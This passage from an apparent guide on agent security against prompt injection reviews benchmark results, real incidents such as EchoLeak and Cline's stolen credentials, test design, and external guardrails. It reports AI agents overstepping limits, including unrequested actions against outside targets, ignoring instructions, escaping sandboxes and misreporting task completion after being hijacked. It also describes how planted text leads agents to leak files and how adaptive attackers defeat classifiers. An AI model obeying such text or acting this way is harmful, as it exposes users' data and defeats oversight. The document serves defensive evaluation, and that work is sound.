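Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, hadn't published any agent security results of its own, so CAISI had no claim to confirm or contradict. A developer who saw only the first result might still have thought GLM-5.2 was very secure. Four months later, its successor, GLM-5.3, resisted Google's strongest attacker in 1 of 100 scenarios and a weaker attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash, in only 8%. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the later test used a newer model and attacks with harmless goals.

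Government tests of Kimi models are less useful for judging the risk of hijacking. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking covers hacking skills, software engineering, science and mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only how well Kimi K3 can attack other systems. A model's skill at these tasks doesn't show how easily a stranger's email can redirect it. The closest evidence on hijacking for Kimi K3 is Google's result, in which it did about as badly as GLM-5.3.

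### GPT-5 in a shopping agent

GPT-5 looked strong in both older comparisons. CAISI never got it to send phishing emails, and in Gray Swan's contest it took the harmful action in only about 1% to 3% of attempts. But *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a June study led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, found that indirect injections succeeded in 42% of runs with one browser agent running on GPT-5 and 53% with another.

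Wang and colleagues tested two publicly available browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, in a simulated online shop. The attacker could write only what an ordinary reviewer or seller could, such as reviews, ratings and product descriptions. They prepared 264 attack cases, 156 of them indirect, and ran each case three times on each agent, paired with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the four combinations, between 41.67% and 68.59% of the indirect attacks succeeded.

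These figures are not comparable with a rate of 1% to 3% in a contest. Wang and colleagues had tried a larger set of attacks on other models and discarded many, including those that didn't run reliably, while the contest counted every failed attempt. The attacks also had different goals. A model trained to avoid phishing may still choose the wrong brand of soft drink, because that doesn't look like a crime.

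Wang and colleagues tested that explanation. When the attacker wanted the agent to buy another product of the kind the user had asked for, the attack worked 71% of the time with BrowserUse and 79% with NanoBrowser. When the product was from a different category, it worked around 30% of the time with both. Attacks apparently work much more often when their goal resembles the user's request. For the email assistant, a changed invoice amount would therefore be more dangerous than a strange demand for passwords.

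The harness affected security as much as the model did. Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attack success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse. Choosing between these models from a published ranking would therefore have made NanoBrowser much more secure but made almost no difference in BrowserUse.

Many of the successful attacks left no obvious trace. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of runs, but the user's task went wrong in fewer than a fifth, so a user who checked only whether the shopping arrived would miss most of them. In a small experiment with images, adding a false promotion to the picture of one pack of soft drinks raised the share of agents choosing that pack from 10% to 77%. A text-only filter would not have detected the change.

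The study is limited to one kind of website and two models that are now old, and it tests no defences. GPT-5 also acted as the judge of whether an attack had succeeded. It agreed with human reviewers in about 91% of cases, so judging errors can't explain success rates above 40%.

The age of the models may matter less than it seems. The attack worked in 71% of runs when agents had to complete the whole shopping task, and in 97% when they started at the planted text. The difference came mostly from agents that got lost before they reached that text. A newer agent that navigates better would reach it more often, so it could be easier to hijack unless its model has also learned to ignore planted instructions.

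### Actions that nobody requested

Some outside tests examine agents that exceed their authority without an attacker's involvement. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes took unrequested actions against targets outside its task. Published figures for how often it did so differ, so the finding is stronger evidence that this happens than of how often. OpenAI says Astra drew about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding work, but a model that improves in that setting can still overstep in another.

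A similar problem appeared in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. The security firm Irregular found that the model repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after being told not to, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. It reached the right answers this way, so it would have received full marks on a test that checked only the answers.

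Neither result translates into a hijacking rate for an agent such as the email assistant.

### Failures in finished products

Researchers have also attacked products already in use. After such an attack, the question is usually whether the model failed by following a stranger's instructions or the software around it failed by letting those instructions do damage. Three well-known cases involved both failures, in different proportions.

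In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a firm's emails and documents. An attacker could exploit the flaw by sending an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions in it, and put confidential information into its reply in a form that sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

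The model wrongly treated an outsider's email as instructions. But the data could leave only because Microsoft's detector missed the attack and Copilot automatically loaded outside content through a trusted address. Microsoft rated the flaw as critical, fixed it on its own servers, and said that no customers had been affected. An attack success rate for the underlying model could not have revealed this route, which was part of Copilot rather than the model.

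A similar case involved Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that Anthropic built on its own models. In January 2026, two days after Cowork launched, the security company PromptArmor showed that a document with hidden instructions could make it send a user's files to an attacker. Anthropic had isolated the agent and blocked most outgoing connections, but it allowed connections to its own service, and the files went to an attacker's account there. PromptArmor demonstrated this attack on the small model Haiku 4.5 and used the same gap to make Opus 4.5 leak data in a different scenario.

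The model that resisted best in Gray Swan's contest failed in a real product within days. This is consistent with Anthropic's published rates, which were never zero for every surface, and the company had warned Cowork's users about prompt injection. The more serious failure was in the network rules. A stricter limit on which account could receive files would have stopped a hijacked model from sending them out, at least by this route.

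The Claude Code GitHub Action lets Anthropic's coding agent work automatically on a software project, for example by sorting the problem reports that users submit. Developers' settings created much of the security risk. By default, the tool responds only to people who have permission to change the project. In December 2025, the security company Aikido warned that some projects had turned this restriction off, which let anyone send text to an agent that might have powerful credentials. Aikido found related weaknesses in projects that used agents from Google and OpenAI.

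Cline, a popular coding assistant, had set up its project in this way. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan publicly described how a stranger could use a problem report to steal the credentials Cline used to release new versions. Days later, someone released an unauthorised version, apparently with credentials stolen through the same weakness. It was downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. The model had followed instructions in a stranger's report, as every model in Gray Swan's contest sometimes did, but Cline had decided who could send the model text and what the model could access.

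## What must a sound security test of an agent contain?

To test an agent's security, someone has to attack the finished agent. A system card could not have revealed the problem with Cline's settings, and it cannot show what will happen when a hostile email reaches the email assistant's tools. The test needs the same parts whether the developer runs it or pays an outsider to do so, and a mistake in an early part can invalidate the result even if the final figure looks normal.

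### Who attacks, and what they want

The developer starts with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they want. For the email assistant, the attacker is anyone who can send the manager an email or an attachment. They can't change the system prompt or the manager's request. They may want bank statements, a higher invoice payment, or a phishing email sent to everyone in the manager's address book.

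*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources of risk separately from the harms, because a hostile email can cause an agent to leak a file or delete one, and a compromised plug-in can also cause a leak. The five sources are the user, outside content, third-party tools, the agent's stored memory, and the agent's own mistakes when no attacker is involved. Combined with seven kinds of harm, they make a grid of 35 cells. A developer can cross out the cells that don't apply, such as those for plug-ins if the agent has none, and write at least one scenario for each of the others.

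The wording of the user's request also affects the result. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted requests by how much they left open and found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and deferred to the content. "Deal with the supplier's email" is therefore riskier than "check the invoice total against the contract and tell me the difference". A developer who tests only precise requests will probably measure a lower attack success rate than the manager's real requests would produce, so it is better to base the test requests on what people ask during a pilot.

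The threat model must also state what the attacker knows. Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the user's request, so they score each planted text against several requests. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, show their attacker the request and acknowledge that this favours the attack. The roofing supplier's case is in between, because the assistant will mostly open an invoice email when someone has asked about an invoice, so an attacker can partly guess the request. Showing the test attacker the request is the more cautious choice, provided the developer says so next to the result.

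### A realistic copy with no way out

The test should use the model version, system prompt, tools, permissions and external guardrails that users will get, with a mailbox about as cluttered as a real one. Results from a simpler setting can be too favourable. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist injection, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo but more than four times as often on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The model also completed only 53.4% of its legitimate tasks there, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo. Both the attacks and the tasks differed between the benchmarks, so how much each contributed is unknown.

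A model may also recognise an artificial environment as a test and behave more carefully there than it would in real use.

The test copy must have no connection to real people or systems, because a hijacked agent will try to carry out the attacker's goal. When CAISI tested whether attackers could make an agent run an untrusted program, it gave the agent a command line inside a Docker container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) used simulated tools with fictitious addresses and records.

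OpenAI's hacking test of July 2026 shows most clearly that isolation can fail. About 700 supposedly isolated agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company that had no part in the test. An email assistant has far less hacking skill and far fewer copies running, but it can do damage much more easily because its job includes sending messages to strangers.

A developer can prevent most accidents with a few precautions:

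- Block all outgoing connections by default, using network rules that the agent can't change.
- Use dummy passwords and keys that open nothing outside the test.
- Replace every address with one at a domain reserved for examples, which can't receive mail. Some of AgentDojo's attack goals name an address at a real public email service. That is harmless in the simulation, but a developer who connected the same goals to a live mail server could send data to whoever owns the address.
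- Before the first run, try to reach an outside website from inside the test environment, and don't start if it works.

The same limits should apply to the attacker if it is also an agent.

### Did the attack arrive?

A sound test must ensure that its attacks reach the agent. Shaw, an independent researcher, audited a benchmark that the paper doesn't name and found that 39 of its 43 attacks had never reached the agent. The harness planted an attack only if a free-text description of its location matched one of four exact phrases. Otherwise it planted nothing, gave no warning, and still counted the run as an attack. The agent then encountered the shared environment's default content, so the benchmark mostly tested one standard attack repeatedly.

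Each scenario specifies exactly where the planted text goes, such as a particular email or file, and the program stops if that place doesn't exist. It also rejects a scenario if the legitimate task would never lead the agent there. After each run, the developer checks the log to confirm that the agent opened the planted text. In Shaw's corrected test, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, opened it in 41 of 43 attacks and obeyed it in none. Without the count of 41, a reader couldn't tell whether the model had resisted the attacks or the planted text had again failed to reach it.

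AgentDojo guards against this by storing the tool calls that each user task requires, which helps its users plant attacks where the agent will look. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes another AgentDojo check, in which the agent receives the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't send five large files when its user asks, its failure to send them to an attacker isn't evidence that it is secure. Damianakis and Psounis ran each goal this way up to 50 times to estimate the highest success rate any attacker could reach.

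Shaw's audit is one author's work on one benchmark, so it can't show how common such faults are. Shaw calls a wider survey of published benchmarks the most valuable next step. But the faults are easy to make, and a developer who builds a test in a hurry could make all of them.

### Why fixed attacks no longer separate strong models

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, which left plenty of room to tell models apart. Damianakis and Psounis tried AgentDojo's standard attack on two current models. It worked in 10.4% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and in 4.1% against Claude Haiku 5.5.

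Those figures make Qwen look about two and a half times as easy to hijack, but the fixed attack hid most of the difference. When Damianakis and Psounis used Climbing the Hill, an adaptive attacker its creators had trained by reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 84.1% of scenarios against Qwen and 5.2% against Haiku. The comparison isn't quite even, since Qwen faced all 949 scenarios and Haiku a sample of 97, and the attacker got 41 attempts per scenario against Qwen and 100 against Haiku. If anything, the extra attempts should have made Haiku look worse.

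Fixed attacks give almost no information about how the strongest models compare. The 4.1% for Haiku is four scenarios out of 97. A stronger model might fail two or three, and a difference of one or two scenarios is too small to rank models. One public collection of results from the test bench of Debenedetti and colleagues also covers no current models, since its 29 agents all run on models from 2025 or earlier.

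Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, warning that it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular one. In January 2025, CAISI added new attacks that raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Its red-teamers had written these attacks for office tasks, but the attacks also worked in the travel, banking and messaging environments. An outsider such as the supplier may therefore not need to know much about a particular assistant to write effective attacks against it.

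Defences, like models, need to be tested against attackers that adapt. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old OpenAI model. When an automated attacker could see which of its texts worked and rewrite them, it succeeded 28.0% of the time.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". An attacker may know which defence the agent uses and design attacks to get around it, or may revise each attack after seeing how the agent responds. A test of the email assistant should allow both, so the developer should tell the attacker about the filter and the approval rules and let the attacker try again after each failure.

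The attacker should also be as capable as the budget allows, because Google DeepMind's strongest attacking model broke a target that weaker ones couldn't. This is a reason for caution about the low figures for Haiku. Damianakis and Psounis's tool did slightly better than Climbing the Hill, succeeding in six of the 97 scenarios, but they used Qwen3.6-35B to write its attacks and didn't try a stronger model.

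### Many attacks or many kinds of attack?

Developers usually reward automated attackers for each success. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse the trick with different wording, so the number of successful attacks rises without anyone learning much more about the target.

He and colleagues measured what this does to a defence. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 combinations of user task and attacker goal. PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of the combinations and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each tool's attacks, and tested both copies against three attack methods not used in training. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of 40 scenarios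 (47.5%), and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11 (27.5%).

The team repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four combinations, but in two of those the difference was only one or two scenarios. In the fourth, the larger collection did better by one scenario. The study is therefore good evidence that collecting more successful attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it makes the defence worse. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* adds that the team chose the 40 scenarios because simple attacks already succeeded in them against the unprotected model, so attacks would succeed less often on ordinary tasks.

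To find out whether repetition was to blame, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each working attack redirected the agent. They reduced the descriptions to short lists of recurring strategies, and scored from 0 to 1 how well each list explained attacks from another source. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rounds. Both tools include checks meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording. RL-Hammer had passed its own by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Their own tool, PIPETTE, gets an extra reward for a successful strategy it hasn't used before, and it reached about 0.60.

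Help Net Security points out that nobody has checked these scores against human judgement, and He et al. don't claim that repetition explains the whole gap. But other results support theirs. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which adding attacks based on just two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Variety matters more in a test than in training, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many Qwen scenarios as the broadest search by Damianakis and Psounis, but over 99% of its successes relied partly on a false claim of authority. Its successes covered 21 of the 34 techniques in a published classification, while the broader search covered 31. A developer who fixed only the weaknesses that Climbing the Hill found could leave several others open.

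A developer should report which techniques the attacker tried, how many attempts each received, and which ones worked. The number of techniques will depend on how they are classified. Damianakis and Psounis used the same classification to generate their attacks and to count them, which may make their tool's attacks look more varied than they are. When they measured variety without the classification, their tool's attacks were the most varied only on the scenarios where AgentDojo's standard attack failed. Across all the AgentDojo scenarios, the attacks from another tool, PIMiner, were equally varied by one comparison of the texts and more varied by the other.

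### What counts as a successful attack

The harness Shaw audited counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, whatever the agent did with it. By that rule, the email assistant would fail every time it sent the manager's reply, because the attacker also wants it to send an email.

Shaw scored the same 258 recorded runs in two ways. When Shaw checked only the name of the tool the agent called, the attack success rate was 21.7% (56 runs). When Shaw also checked the arguments, such as the recipient's address, it was 1.2% (three runs). A sound test should define the attacker's goal as a specific action, such as emailing a bank statement to an address outside the firm, and count only that action as a successful attack.

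Correcting both the delivery and scoring faults lowered the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 62.8% to 0%. Shaw warns that this result doesn't show that the model is safe, since the attacks were static and cruder or better-adapted ones might work.

A very strict rule for counting successful attacks can hide problems too. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence that turns text into images, adds a relaxed score that also counts harmful tool calls with wrong or incomplete arguments. In one set of trials the attack success rate was zero, but the records showed that the agents had often put off a payment because details were missing. An attacker who supplied those details might have succeeded. Developers should therefore report completed attacks as the main result and partial ones beside it.

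A test should report a separate success rate for each of the attacker's goals. CAISI's average of 57% covered five goals with very different success rates. Attempts to make the agent run a malicious program often succeeded and could have given the attacker control of the user's computer. Attempts to steal files on a large scale succeeded much less often, but CAISI argues that developers should still take them seriously because of the damage such theft would do. For the email assistant, an average success rate across calendar changes and stolen bank statements would mean very little.

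It also helps to know why an attack failed. Li and colleagues separately score whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the attack, and whether it finished the user's task. They tested 12 models and found that agents often avoided harm without recognising the attack. An assistant that ignores a hostile email only because it is busy with another one may cause harm the next time it receives one.

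The developer should record whether a hijacked agent tells the user, but should count the attack as successful either way. Gray Swan's contest counted attacks only if the agent stayed silent about them, which lowered the published success rates. In Shaw's tests of GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, one of 43 attacks worked when the agent had no added defences. In that case, the agent told the user only that the legitimate task was complete.

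### Can the assistant still do its job?

AgentDojo reports three measures, and a developer needs all of them:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked scenarios in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal.

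Suppose the email assistant completes 90% of its tasks normally and 60% under attack, and the targeted attack success rate is 2%. Hostile emails have stopped it from doing a third of its usual work, which may be all that a malicious sender wants. Someone who looked only at the 2% would think the assistant was fairly secure.

A defense can block attacks and still leave the agent completing few of its tasks. According to Help Net Security, a detector called PromptGuard blocked slightly more of one kind of attack than PIPETTE's training did, but it threw out every document it flagged, including information the agent needed. The agent completed 16.19% of its tasks under that attack, compared with 58.10% for the agent trained with PIPETTE. He et al. also trained four versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the older attack tools. A developer who looked only at security would have picked the version with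 the lowest attack success rate, 15.0%, but that version also completed the fewest tasks when nobody was attacking, 15.46%, down from 40.21% before the training.

A less obvious problem arises when the right action depends on an instruction in the content. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that a user had authorised to change a password. The unprotected model retrieved the verification code through its tools and finished the job, but after training against injection it stopped and asked the user for the code, although the user had told it to complete the task alone. The test of the email assistant should therefore include emails with legitimate instructions, such as a supplier's request to quote a reference number in the reply, because otherwise an assistant that ignores everything in an email will get full marks.

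Shaw also found a fault in how the audited benchmark measured utility. All its scenarios shared a handful of emails and files and one database table, so some legitimate tasks required files that didn't exist. The harness counted the resulting errors as tasks wrongly blocked by the defence. Even an agent with no defence had a high rate of wrongly blocked tasks, which revealed the fault. In Shaw's own runs, separating out these failures lowered that rate from 10.3% to 6.7%.

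The same fault had made the model Gemma 4 12B look incapable of using tools, although it passed all ten of Shaw's simple tool-use tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten, so Shaw treats its security as impossible to measure, since an agent that can't use tools can't carry out an attack. A developer can avoid both errors by giving each scenario its own complete set of emails and files, and by running every legitimate task without attacks or defences before the test begins.

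### How many trials are enough

A model's output varies between runs, so an attack that fails once can work the next time. This is why CAISI's average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80% when it tried each attack 25 times. The developer should estimate how many attempts a real attacker could make and allow that many in every scenario. An outsider who can email the assistant every day without anyone noticing could easily make 25.

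The number of scenarios depends on what the developer wants to claim. Suppose the claim is that attacks succeed in fewer than 1% of scenarios, with 95% confidence. Solved for n, the number of independent trials, the earlier formula for zero successes gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

so the test needs 299 trials without a success. A single successful attack raises the requirement considerably.

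| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no successes | Trials needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 2% | 149 | 236 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

A trial here means one scenario attacked with the full budget. With 25 attempts each, 299 scenarios take up to 7,475 runs of the agent. The main obstacle may be writing 299 scenarios that really differ, which is much harder than running them. Damianakis and Psounis, for example, made about 305,000 runs against Qwen in 96 hours of GPU time.

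Rewordings can't make up the number, because they aren't independent. If the assistant ignores a false claim of authority in one email, it will probably ignore nine other versions of the same claim, so the ten failures together tell the developer little more than the first one did. A rough rule from survey statistics gives the effective number of trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each attack and ρ is the correlation between their results. Take 300 trials made up of 30 attacks in ten versions each. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 55 independent trials, and zero successes would support a claim of roughly "below 5%". If all versions of an attack always had the same result, the 300 trials would be worth 30, and the claim would be "below 10%".

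Small tests are also poor at comparing defences. In Shaw's test of GPT-5.6 Terra, restricting the agent's tools reduced successful attacks from one in 43 to none. Shaw reports that the 95% interval for zero successes still reached 8.2%, and concludes that calling any of the tested defences the best "would be noise". A developer with 60 good scenarios should claim only that the rate of successful attacks is below 5%.

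### What to keep

The benchmark that Shaw audited saved only overall percentages. Nobody could look up what an agent had done in a particular run, so the other faults stayed hidden until Shaw compared the code with the data. The reported statistics were also unreliable because they were calculated from rounded percentages.

Shaw's replacement saves two kinds of record. The first describes the whole test, including the model, the defence, the date, the software versions, and a digital fingerprint of the scenarios that would reveal any later change to them. The second describes each run. For the email assistant, it would include the contents of the mailbox, the planted text and its location, every tool call with its arguments and result, any guardrail that blocked a call, the final reply, and the reason for the score. With these records, Shaw could rescore old runs without paying for new ones,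 and an outside reviewer could check a developer's result by rescoring its runs. The records also contain working attacks, so the developer should restrict access to them.

### When to test again

A result applies to the agent as it was on the day of the test. The following changes call for a new one:

- The provider releases a new version of the model, or the developer changes the thinking setting or the fallback model.
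- The provider or the developer changes a safeguard, including a change meant to reduce false alarms.
- The developer rewrites the system prompt or the description of a tool.
- The assistant gets a new tool or wider permissions, or no longer needs the manager's approval for some action.
- The assistant starts to read a new kind of content, such as shared calendars, or begins to store memories between tasks.
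- A different group of people can now send it text, as when a firm opens an internal assistant to its customers.
- Someone publishes a new attack technique, or an attack succeeds in real use.

After a small change to the system prompt, the developer may need only to replay the saved attacks and the legitimate tasks, which can be automated. But a replay doesn't test the agent against new attacks. When the agent gets a new model, tool or source of content, an adaptive attacker should start again from scratch. It is also worth repeating the adaptive attack every few months, even if the agent hasn't changed, because attackers will have better models by then. Where the provider allows it, the developer should pin the agent to one version of the model, so that the provider can't replace it with one the developer hasn't tested.

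## Which guardrails can a developer place outside the model, and what do they stop?

A developer can't retrain a rented model that sometimes follows instructions in hostile emails, but can change almost everything around it. The developer can use some external guardrails to reduce the hostile text that reaches the model, and others to limit what the model can do when some gets through.

### One hostile email on its way through the assistant

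Suppose a thief with access to the roofing supplier's account sends an invoice that contains a hidden request for the firm's bank statements. The manager asks the assistant to check the invoice and reply. The developer has several chances to stop the attack:

1. When the mailbox search returns the email, a classifier can scan the text and withhold it if it looks like an injection.
2. If the model reads the email and asks for the bank statements, a second model can judge whether that tool call serves the manager's request. A fixed rule can also refuse the call, for example because the file search has no access to the finance folder.
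3. If the model does get the statements, a data-flow rule can refuse to put them into a message to the supplier.
4. If the model tries to upload them to a website instead, a network rule can block the connection.
5. Before the reply goes out, the manager can read it and reject it.

The classifier and the second model learned their task from examples, so they make mistakes that an attacker can search for. Permissions and network rules are ordinary code, so a persuasive email has no effect on them. They fail when the developer writes the wrong rule or leaves another route open.

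### Models that check text and tool calls

A classifier for injected text is usually a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It scores each text, and the harness withholds any text that scores above a threshold. Developers like classifiers because they can add one without changing the main model. But a hostile sentence in an invoice can read like an ordinary office rule, so a classifier strict enough to catch it will also block real office rules.

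*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on 12 defences, most of them originally published with reported attack success rates near zero. The automated attackers were adaptive and had plenty of computing power. When the defence was a classifier, the attacker also saw the classifier's score for every attempt.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
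|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model to resist | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

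The researchers tested each defence on the kind of task its makers had used, so readers can't use the table to rank them. Two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks rather than prompt injection.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. The participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, which the supplier couldn't do. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, but did not try to measure how much effort this would take in practice.

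So a developer shouldn't treat any of these 12 defences as a firm boundary. Classifiers can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that they stop some unsophisticated attacks, and Anthropic's auto mode stopped every attack in the company's browser test of Opus 5. But a classifier can also make an agent much less useful. In the PIPETTE study, an agent protected by PromptGuard failed at most of its tasks under attack.

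*The Attacker Moves Second* covered only some kinds of defence, so it does not prove that nothing works against prompt injection, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Of the 12 defences it tested, only six, the classifiers and hidden checks, are external guardrails. Nasr and colleagues did not test tool permissions, sandboxes, network rules, user approvals or designs that separate instructions from data. Five of them had helped create one such design, CaMeL, so it needs the same testing by other researchers.

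A second model can check each proposed tool call against the user's request. If the user asked the agent to check a roofing invoice, the second model should flag a call that fetches bank statements. But if it also reads a hostile email that misled the agent, the email may mislead it too.

Google's Chrome browser tries to avoid this problem with the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that sees information about the proposed action but not the unfiltered web page (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). The critic can veto an action and send the main model feedback for a new plan. Because it has less context, it may approve a harmful action that resembles the user's request. Wang and colleagues found that attacks with goals resembling the user's request worked best against shopping agents. Parker gives no success rates for the critic, but Google offers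 up to $20,000 to outside researchers who breach Chrome's security boundaries.

Judges also block legitimate work. In a small test by Shaw, adding a judge raised the rate of wrongly blocked tasks to 11.5% without improving security.

Some developers attach a warning to untrusted content and rely on the model to heed it. In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) tested warnings on agents in which an attacker had already installed a malicious tool. Without a warning, the agents went along with the attack in 90.6% of runs. A label that told them to inspect the tool's code first, and to refuse if they couldn't, reduced this to 9.4%. The rate rose to 61.7% when the attacker had also planted a false memory that the user had approved the tool, so the label's protection depended on what else was in the context. Han doesn't consider such labels a substitute for permissions or sandboxing.

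### Fixed rules and least privilege

A developer can write rules that block a tool call based on its arguments. For example, a rule might let the assistant reply only to the supplier named in the manager's request. This would stop an email to an unknown address, but not the attack above, because the thief wants the bank statements sent to the supplier's own account. The network rules that let files out of Claude Cowork had a similar gap.

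A rule against attachments would help a little more, but the model could still copy the figures into the message. Rules on arguments work best when the permitted values are few and harmless. For example, a payment tool might be able to pay only approved accounts, up to a fixed amount.

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access that its job requires. If the file search can't open the finance folder, the thief can't get the bank statements through the assistant, even if he or she gains full control of the model through the email. But the assistant also can't answer when the manager asks about the firm's bank balance. The developer can reduce this problem by granting access for one request at a time.

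The harness can also choose the tools for each request before the model reads any outside text. In the Microsoft paper *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that asks the model at the start which tools it will need and removes the rest. On AgentDojo, the filter reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20. An attack that needs only the remaining tools can still work. For example, a request to check an invoice leaves the mailbox, the files and the send tool available. Shaw also found that restricting tools in this way prevented little legitimate work.

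### What NVIDIA's red team kept finding

Many developers haven't set even basic limits, according to NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*. The company's red team spent six months assessing agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. Four faults recurred in the agents it could exploit:

- Too many people could use the agent. Some agents held one person's credentials but answered anyone authorised to use the internal network.
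- The agent's tools let an attacker run arbitrary programs. Even permission to write files could be enough, because other software might later run what the agent had written.
- Nothing limited the agent's outgoing connections.
- Passwords and keys were in plain text where the agent could read them.

For the first fault, NVIDIA recommends restricting each agent to named users and matching its permissions to those of the person using it. Developers should avoid command-line tools where they can. An agent that needs one should run only a short list of permitted commands, in an isolated environment. Outgoing connections should be off by default, except for the few the agent's tasks require. A separate secrets manager should hold the credentials and issue short-lived ones with narrow permissions.

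Where developers had properly restricted outgoing connections, the red team had to do everything through the agent itself, which made its attacks slower and less reliable. But network rules didn't protect secrets that the agent could read. The red team often got the agent to reveal them in the chat, a little at a time.

The red team also found that judging models and warnings in the system prompt routinely failed. A judging model tends to accept everyday programming commands, such as those that run tests or install packages, but an attacker who controls the inputs can use the same commands to run almost anything. A list of permitted commands that includes these commands has the same weakness.

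NVIDIA refers only to "multiple" agents and describes patterns rather than rates, so we can't tell from its findings how common each fault is. Most of its examples involve people who could chat with the agent, a stronger position than that of a supplier who can only send an email. NVIDIA also has an interest in the advice, because one of the sandboxes it recommends, OpenShell, is its own. But it names Docker as an alternative, and its main recommendations are standard security practice that developers can follow with other companies' tools.

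The email assistant doesn't need a command line at all, so its developer can avoid the second fault by leaving that tool out.

### Sandboxes and hidden credentials

A sandbox controls which files an agent's process can read or change and which addresses it can contact. It could stop the assistant from uploading bank statements to a stranger's website, but not from emailing them to the supplier, because sending email is part of the assistant's job.

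SC Media, in a guide based on material from the security company Sophos, reports that most harnesses have some kind of sandbox but often leave it off by default. It also warns that agents have escaped sandboxes, sometimes because they couldn't finish their task inside one. It prefers cloud environments to sandboxes on the user's own computer because they separate the agent more thoroughly from the user's files and other programs.

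Developers can also keep passwords away from the agent. The agent asks for a service by name, and a separate program adds the password to the request and returns only the answer. The model then has no password to reveal, but if the agent writes the web address, an attacker may be able to redirect the request and the password with it.

SC Media therefore recommends "sealed" tools, where the agent can choose only the tool and a few parameters, and the separate program fixes the address and format of the request. For the email assistant, one such tool could look up an invoice in the accounting system by number. A hijacked assistant could still request the wrong invoice, but it couldn't send the accounting password anywhere. SC Media found no single project that fully provides such tools, so a developer would have to build part of the system.

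### When the manager has to approve

If the harness shows the manager every outgoing message with its recipient and attachments, the manager has a good chance of noticing the bank statements. The harness should build this display from the actual tool call, because a hijacked model could write a misleading summary. The manager is less likely to notice a wrong amount in an otherwise normal reply, especially if they don't open the contract.

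Approval also becomes less effective the more often the assistant asks. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* argues that constant approval scales poorly, makes people less vigilant and removes much of the benefit of having an agent. Someone who has approved 50 harmless replies will probably read the next one less carefully. It is better for the harness to request approval only for actions that could do serious harm or break a rule, and to give the reason for each request.

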